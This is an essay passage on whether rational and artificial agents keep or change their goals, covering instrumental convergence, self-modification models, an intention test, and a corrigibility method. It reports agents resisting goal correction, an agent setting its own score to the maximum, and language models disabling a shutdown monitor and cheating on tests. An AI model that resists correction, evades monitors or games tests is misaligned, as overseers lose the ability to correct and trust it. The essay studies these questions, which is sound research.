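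Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives more systematic support to the claim about what rationality favours. He uses decision theory to ask what instrumentally rational agents would choose if their intrinsic desires were picked at random. He finds a bias towards choices that preserve their desires, as Bostrom conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. A bias across many possible agents doesn't determine what any particular one will do, since that agent might want the very thing that would change its desires. But his result makes it harder to say that goal preservation has nothing to do with instrumental rationality.

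### Wanting to get what one wants

Whether keeping a goal helps an agent depends on what the agent wants. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. He considers probabilistic accounts, among others. On a simple version, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about. By that standard, Marian promotes a blue wall by pressing the button. But if all she wanted was never to have an unfulfilled goal, she would promote that by letting her goal for the wall lapse, and perhaps by having no further goals about walls.

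In formal models of self-modification, some agents judge the future by their present goals, and others care about satisfying whatever goals they will have later. People seem to do both. Suppose Ida wants the marsh to stay wet and also wants to be content. If she could take a pill that made her love dry fields, she would have to choose between these two wants.

A similar choice comes up in a dispute between the philosophers Dale Dorsey and Chris Heathwood over whether people have reason to fit their desires to the world. Heathwood defends a theory of well-being on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If that is right, it appears that she can make her life better either by changing the world so that it contains what she wants or by coming to want what it already contains.

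Imagine that after her knee injury, Ida could take a pill that replaced her longing to sail with an equally strong desire to sit on a bench and look at the harbour. She would then have what she wanted every fine afternoon. On a desire theory of well-being, she seems to have a self-interested reason to take the pill, and taking it does seem sensible. It is harder to accept that a prisoner who takes a pill to make him love his cell does as well for himself as one who gets out. A defender of the theory could say that the released prisoner will satisfy many more desires over his life. A critic could reply that even if the pill were strong enough to make up the difference, we would still rather be released.

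The two cases also differ in what the person could achieve by keeping the old desire. The prisoner might escape or win an appeal, and he is more likely to try if he goes on wanting to be free. Ida can't sail however much she wants to, so the second step of Bostrom's argument fails in her case, and the argument gives her no reason to keep the desire.

Shemmer extends his view to the theory of reasons held by Mark Schroeder (not the Schroeder who identifies desire with the brain's reward system). If someone likes dancing, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for her to go, and Shemmer thinks it is also a reason for her to keep her desire to dance. But if she would never have another chance to dance, keeping the desire wouldn't help her satisfy it. So an agent may be able to give up a hopeless desire without acting against it.

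An agent without well-being would have no self-interested reason to adjust its goals in either direction. If it had the goal of reporting success as often as possible, it could find it convenient to aim at things that were going to happen anyway. But that would be because of the content of that particular goal, not because it had goals at all.

### Can a goal stay the same while everything else changes?

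Wolfhart Totschnig challenges the claim that a rational artificial agent would never change its final goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on his work, describes the usual argument for this claim. The agent's goal is a utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome. An agent that cares only about getting the highest score will not choose an action that it foresees would alter the rule, because it would then stop maximising its score under the current rule.

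In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Totschnig objects that this argument relies on questionable assumptions about what goals are. He thinks an AI with general intelligence may well modify its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world.

Suppose a machine has the final goal of serving human beings, and that it learned what a human being is from ordinary healthy adults. Later it learns about embryos, people in permanent comas, and the possibility of running a copy of someone's mind on a computer. It now has to decide which of these its goal covers. Resolving to keep its original goal won't settle this, because that goal didn't specify whether they count as human beings. Whatever the machine decides, its goal will be more definite than before.

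Perhaps the machine has only worked out what its goal meant all along. Bostrom allows for something like this in a note, where he says that an agent whose view of what the world contains has changed may have to translate its old goal into new terms. In some cases this is clearly all that happens. Learning that water is H₂O, for example, didn't change what thirsty people wanted. But if two translations fit the old goal equally well, and would lead the machine to treat comatose patients in opposite ways, it is less clear that either is the same goal as before. The old goal also gives the machine no reason to prefer one translation to the other.

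So an agent could do its best to preserve its goal and still end up with a somewhat different one. This is a good objection to the claim that rational agents never change their final goals, but a weaker one to the claim that they have reason to keep those goals. A machine that already fully understood what paperclips are, and wanted as many as possible, would not stop wanting them merely because it learned more chemistry.

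### Likely for whom?

An agent may have a reason to keep its goals and still lose them, because it doesn't notice the reason or can't prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons, so he concentrates on agents far more intelligent than people. He observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what their values are.

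An agent may also be likely to preserve its goals without being required to. In comments on the paper, Southan finds it plausible that people will probably build AI systems that tend to protect their goals, because humans are roughly like that and current systems seem to be a bit like that too. But he objects to expecting this on the basis of instrumental rationality alone. He adds that an argument from how people are likely to build AI systems has a narrower scope than Omohundro and Bostrom might want, since the convergence thesis should also apply to a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

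This leaves less disagreement about prediction than the paper's abstract suggests. Both sides can agree that whether a particular machine will keep its goals depends partly on how people built it and what it wants. They disagree about what to expect of an agent when we know only that it is very good at choosing means to its ends. If having a goal gives such an agent even a slight reason to keep it, and nothing else the agent wants counts against keeping it, Bostrom's prediction seems reasonable when the agent faces a choice like Marian's.

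But agents don't always face such a choice. Marian does, because she knows on the first evening that her goal will be gone by morning, and she has a button that would save it. A retired teacher who gradually stops caring about grammar never has such a moment to decide. Each year she minds a misplaced apostrophe a little less, and by the time she notices the change, she may not want to reverse it.

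## When would an artificial agent change its own goals, and would it do so intentionally?

Marian's button would save her goal, but an artificial agent might have one that replaces its goal, since the goal could be part of a program the agent can edit. Whether the agent would press the button depends on which goal it uses to judge the result. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works this out mathematically for three kinds of agent.

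### Three agents and a button

In their model, at each time step the agent acts in the world and selects the utility function it will have at the next step, which can be the one it has now. The model allows the agent to give itself any goal at any time, which exaggerates what a real program could do.

To compare its options, an agent adds up the scores it expects from future steps. For an agent deciding at step t, the value of an option is the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u over the steps k = t, t+1, t+2 and so on. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and u is a utility function. The three agents differ in which utility function they use and in what they expect to do later:

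- A *hedonistic* agent scores each step by the goal it will have just after that step.
- A *realistic* agent scores every step by its present goal, and foresees that a new goal would change its behaviour.
- An *ignorant* agent also scores every step by its present goal, but expects to go on behaving as it does now, whatever goal it gives itself.

Suppose an agent will run a factory for ten more steps, making 10 paperclips a step. Under its current goal, each paperclip is worth 1 point. Pressing a button would give it a new goal, under which each step is worth 100 points whatever happens. Pressing the button takes no time and leaves the machines running. With the new goal, the agent would gain nothing by making paperclips, so let's assume it would stop. The table ignores γ.

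| Agent | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 | Presses |
| Realistic | 0, because it foresees that production would stop | 100 | Leaves the button alone |
| Ignorant | 100, because it expects to go on making paperclips | 100 | Either |

The ignorant agent is indifferent only because the button stops production indirectly, through the new goal. If pressing the button cut the power to the machines, this agent would foresee the lost production and not press the button.

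Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a goal that awards the highest possible score in every situation. In their example, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug that lets it permanently set its score to the maximum by typing a command. A hedonistic agent will type the command, while a realistic one will see that it would then play worse chess and will keep looking for good moves.

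The theorem about realistic agents implies that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, any later policy it gives itself will also choose the best actions for that goal in the situations it reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. The theorem assumes that a rational agent maximises its score, so it can't settle whether Southan and colleagues are right that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational.

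The theorem also has two assumptions that exclude most of Bostrom's exceptions. The first is that an agent's score depends only on what it does and observes, not on which goals it has. This rules out final goals about one's own goals, such as wanting to be moved by compassion. The second is that the world responds only to the agent's outward behaviour, not to its goals. This rules out cases like Joe's, where someone else responds to what the agent wants. Without this second assumption, a realistic agent in Joe's place would give itself the desire to return Martha's help.

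### Aims and side effects

An agent can change its goal without trying to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

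Under this test, the hedonistic agent changes its goal intentionally. If it were going to get the new goal even without pressing the button, not pressing would also be worth 1,000. But it doesn't intend to stop production, because if the machines were going to stop anyway, pressing would still be worth 1,000 and not pressing would be worth 0.

If the ignorant agent presses the button, it doesn't intend to change its goal. Not pressing was just as good without any guarantee, so no effect of pressing the button explains why the agent pressed it.

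A realistic agent might change its goal knowingly but as a side effect. Suppose it could install an upgrade that doubles production to 20 paperclips a step, but a fault will replace its goal after eight steps, and it will then stop making paperclips. The upgrade is worth 8 × 20 = 160 by its present goal, and going on as before is worth 10 × 10 = 100, so it installs the upgrade. It would still prefer the upgrade if it were going to lose its goal after eight steps anyway, since going on as before would then be worth only 80. It therefore intends to produce more paperclips but doesn't intend to change its goal. Similarly, someone who takes a well-paid job, expecting that it will make her greedy, may not intend to become greedy.

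An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. She would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. The full test is therefore to find a smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Alice intends all three benefits, but not the newsletter the charity sends her. Similarly, an agent might simplify its goal partly to save memory and partly to make itself easier for others to trust. If neither benefit alone were enough reason to make the change, it would intend both.

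Under this test, an agent also intends the means to its ends. A robot that acquires coffee beans to make coffee intends to acquire them. So if an agent adopts a cooperative goal to get someone's help, it intends to change its goal, even though its ultimate aim is to get the help.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia with two buttons. Sia's only goal is to push the left button as often as possible, but pushing either button gives Sia the goal of pushing the other one instead. Gallow concludes that changing its goals is Sia's best means of achieving them.

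Suppose there is time for only one push. Sia will push the left button and lose its goal, but it doesn't push the button in order to lose the goal. It would still push the left button if the right one were guaranteed to have the same effect on its goals. By Ward and colleagues' test, Sia intends to push the left button, and the change of goal is a side effect. The example still shows that an agent can have good reason to do something that will change its goal.

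### Does the agent do it, and does it do it directly?

Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from whether it acts intentionally. Their test identifies what an agent chose an action for, but it assumes that the agent chose something. This assumption matters for deviant causes. In one of their examples, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him becomes so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say that he didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Davidson's climber knew what would happen if he loosened his hold, but he never decided to loosen it.

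A program could have a similar accident. It might plan to replace its goal but use so much memory working out how that it crashes. The crash might happen to leave it with the goal it had planned to install. The plan would have caused the change the program wanted, but the program would not have made the change intentionally.

When nothing goes wrong, the hedonistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model changes its goal intentionally and directly. It selects its next utility function as part of its action at each step, so it doesn't have to do anything else first. The change is also value-independent, because paperclips neither become nor seem less desirable beforehand. If a utility function amounts to a set of intrinsic desires, this agent desires at will.

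However, the model includes this power by assumption, without an explanation of how a machine could have it. The chess player has to type a command and the paperclip maker has to press a button, so their changes of goal, though value-independent, are not basic. An engineer could perhaps build a program in which deciding on a goal consisted in writing it to the place from which the program reads its goal. If we allow that people raise their arms directly, it would then seem arbitrary to deny that the program changed its goal directly.

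Millgram could reply that the program didn't change a desire, because the agents in the model act on whatever utility function they have and never consider whether doing so would be crazy. On the theory that a desire is just a disposition to act, the program did change a desire, but on Stampe and Oddie's theory, something would also have to appear good to the program for it to have one.

### How often would an agent want to change?

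Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies only to agents that don't care which goals they have. Gallow also considers agents that may care, and asks how likely Sia is to keep its desires if we know nothing about what they are.

In the simplest example, Sia first decides whether to keep its desires or change them, and later chooses between two outcomes, *a* and *b*. If it changes its desires, it will choose *a*. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever it now prefers.

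Suppose Sia cares only about whether it gets *a* or *b*. If it prefers *a*, keeping and changing its desires are equally good, because it will get *a* in both cases. If it prefers *b*, keeping them is better. So changing its desires is never better, whichever outcome it prefers.

If Sia also cares about whether its desires change, it might prefer to change them. It has three results to compare: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. It will keep its desires unless it likes the last result best. Gallow concludes that the probability of keeping them is more than 50%. If we also assume that Sia's liking for each result comes from the same probability distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability is two in three. With ten later outcomes instead of two, it would be ten in eleven.

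Keeping its desires therefore benefits Sia because it will then make the later choice according to the desires it has now, rather than different ones. When Sia does prefer to change, it likes the prospect of having different desires better than anything it could get with its present ones. By Ward and colleagues' test, it would then intend the change.

Gallow expects this reasoning to apply to many other decisions but doesn't prove that it applies to all of them. Developers also don't pick goals at random, and an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire.

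Gallow's result also doesn't show that an agent would want to survive. He found a tendency not to want one's desires changed, and an agent could have this tendency and not mind if someone switched it off. In a reply to a reader, he points out that an agent that dies hasn't kept its desires, but it hasn't changed them either.

### Letting someone else change them

Developers may want to correct an agent's goal if they misspecified it. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist this, because the correction looks like a loss when judged by its current goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one, meaning a goal that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates its developers send through approved channels.

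His main example is an agent that has to cross a grid to reach a target. On the way, it passes a tile that sometimes sends a request to shut down, which he treats as a kind of goal update. Pressing a button elsewhere on the grid prevents these requests. If the agent is free to refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses them. If its developers forbid refusals, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it goes back and forth over the tile to trigger a request. The developers want it to go straight to the target and shut down if asked.

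Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so a detour to prevent updates would waste time. It then rewards the agent as soon as it selects an action. This reward is the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent gets it even if it accepts updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It cares only about this immediate reward. The table illustrates this with invented values and a bonus of 0.1.

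| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the corrigible goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refusing requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accepting requests | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refusing requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accepting requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent's best action is now to go straight to the target and accept requests. It has no reason to seek requests, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one comes. In Hudson's experiment with a grid of this kind, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while agents trained by the other methods he tried almost never did.

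A corrigible agent of this kind also has no incentive to change its own goal. The hedonistic agent pressed the button because the new goal would raise its later scores, but Hudson's agent receives its reward before its action takes effect, so changing its goal can't increase that reward. His proof, like Everitt and colleagues' theorem, covers only goals that are not about the agent's own goals.

When this agent accepts an update, its developers change its goal. The agent accepts intentionally, but by Ward and colleagues' test it doesn't intend its goal to change. Even if the update were going to happen anyway, the agent would still accept it to get the bonus. The agent is like a volunteer who signs a consent form because the clinic pays for signatures, and who doesn't care whether the treatment will alter his tastes.

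### Where are a language model's goals?

A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, has no utility function stored in one place that it could read or replace. Its output depends on the text it is given and on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with a mechanism that stores and stabilises them. Without such a mechanism to examine, we have to judge mostly from behaviour whether a model has a goal and whether that goal has changed.

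It is hard to tell whether an agent's goal has changed, even in simpler systems. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of one of these agents, it ignored the coin and went to the end as usual. It had apparently learned to reach the end of the level, not to get the coin. An observer who assumed that the coin was its goal might have thought that moving the coin had changed that goal.

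Ward and colleagues also tried a behavioural version of their test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When someone who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to try self-treatment. When the same question added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Its answer changed once help was guaranteed, which suggests that it had been trying to get the person help.

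The same procedure went wrong with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make the explosive. More probably, the added sentence led GPT-4 to recognize what it was translating. Guaranteeing an outcome for a language model usually means adding text to the prompt, and that text can affect the answer in other ways.

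Hudson also tested his method on three language models by describing the corrigible goal in their instructions. He gave them programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, and told them a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they meant to cheat. Without the corrigible goal, models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time on average. With the goal in their instructions, the rate fell to 1%. They still cheated on about nine tasks in ten, so they seem to have kept trying to pass the tests but stopped trying to avoid being shut down.

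In this experiment, Hudson, not the models themselves, changed the models' aims by giving them different instructions. It is also unclear whether an aim that comes from instructions is a final goal. If a model pursues it only because training has disposed the model to follow instructions, the aim is more like a realizer desire than an intrinsic one. One could check this by cancelling the instruction partway through a task. If the model stopped at once, it probably was not pursuing the aim for its own sake.

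Hudson cites evidence that some language models act to keep their preferences during training.

### Could a language model change its own goals?

One might ask a model whether it would like to have different values. Its answer could express something like a second-order desire, but it could also repeat what people usually say in its training text. The answer would be better evidence of such a desire if the model gave it in different settings and then acted on it when it had a real choice. Even so, a model that wanted different values might, like Jane, have no idea how to change the ones it has.

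A model's aims might also shift during a long task without any training. Suppose someone asks a model to fix a fault in a program, and it starts by speeding up the program's tests so that it can find the fault sooner. After some hours, most of the text it is working from is about speed, and it keeps speeding up the tests even though it has long since found the fault. The model's own work produced this change, but the model never aimed at it, just as the retired teacher never aimed to stop caring about grammar. If the model merely forgot why it wanted faster tests, its final goal may not have changed.

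A model could change itself more deliberately by writing examples for its own training. Suppose it writes thousands of conversations in which an assistant politely tells people they are wrong, and a program then trains the model on them. If the model wrote them in order to care less about pleasing people, and would not have written them if its developers were going to make the same change anyway, it intended the change. If the training then worked as the model expected, the model changed its goal intentionally. Its developers would share responsibility if they set up the training and let it run. If the model wrote the conversations only because someone asked for examples of polite disagreement, any change in its goals would be a side effect.

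This change would be indirect, like Ida's winter with the field guides, because the model would make it by writing the examples and waiting for the training to take effect. It might also be value-independent, if the training strengthened a habit without changing how good anything seemed to the model.

A language model might come closest to desiring at will by writing, as it reasons, that it will pursue something else from now on. In ordinary use this doesn't change its weights, but the sentence becomes part of the text that guides what it does next. For a system that reasons by writing, writing the sentence may itself be the decision, rather than a step in carrying it out. If so, the model could change its aim intentionally and as a basic action.

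But the result may be closer to an intention than to an intrinsic desire. Joe could resolve to help Martha without wanting to, and a model could write down an aim and follow it for the rest of a conversation while its standing dispositions stayed the same. Researchers could test this by deleting the written aim and seeing what the model does. If it immediately returned to its old aim, the written one had probably served only as a reminder.
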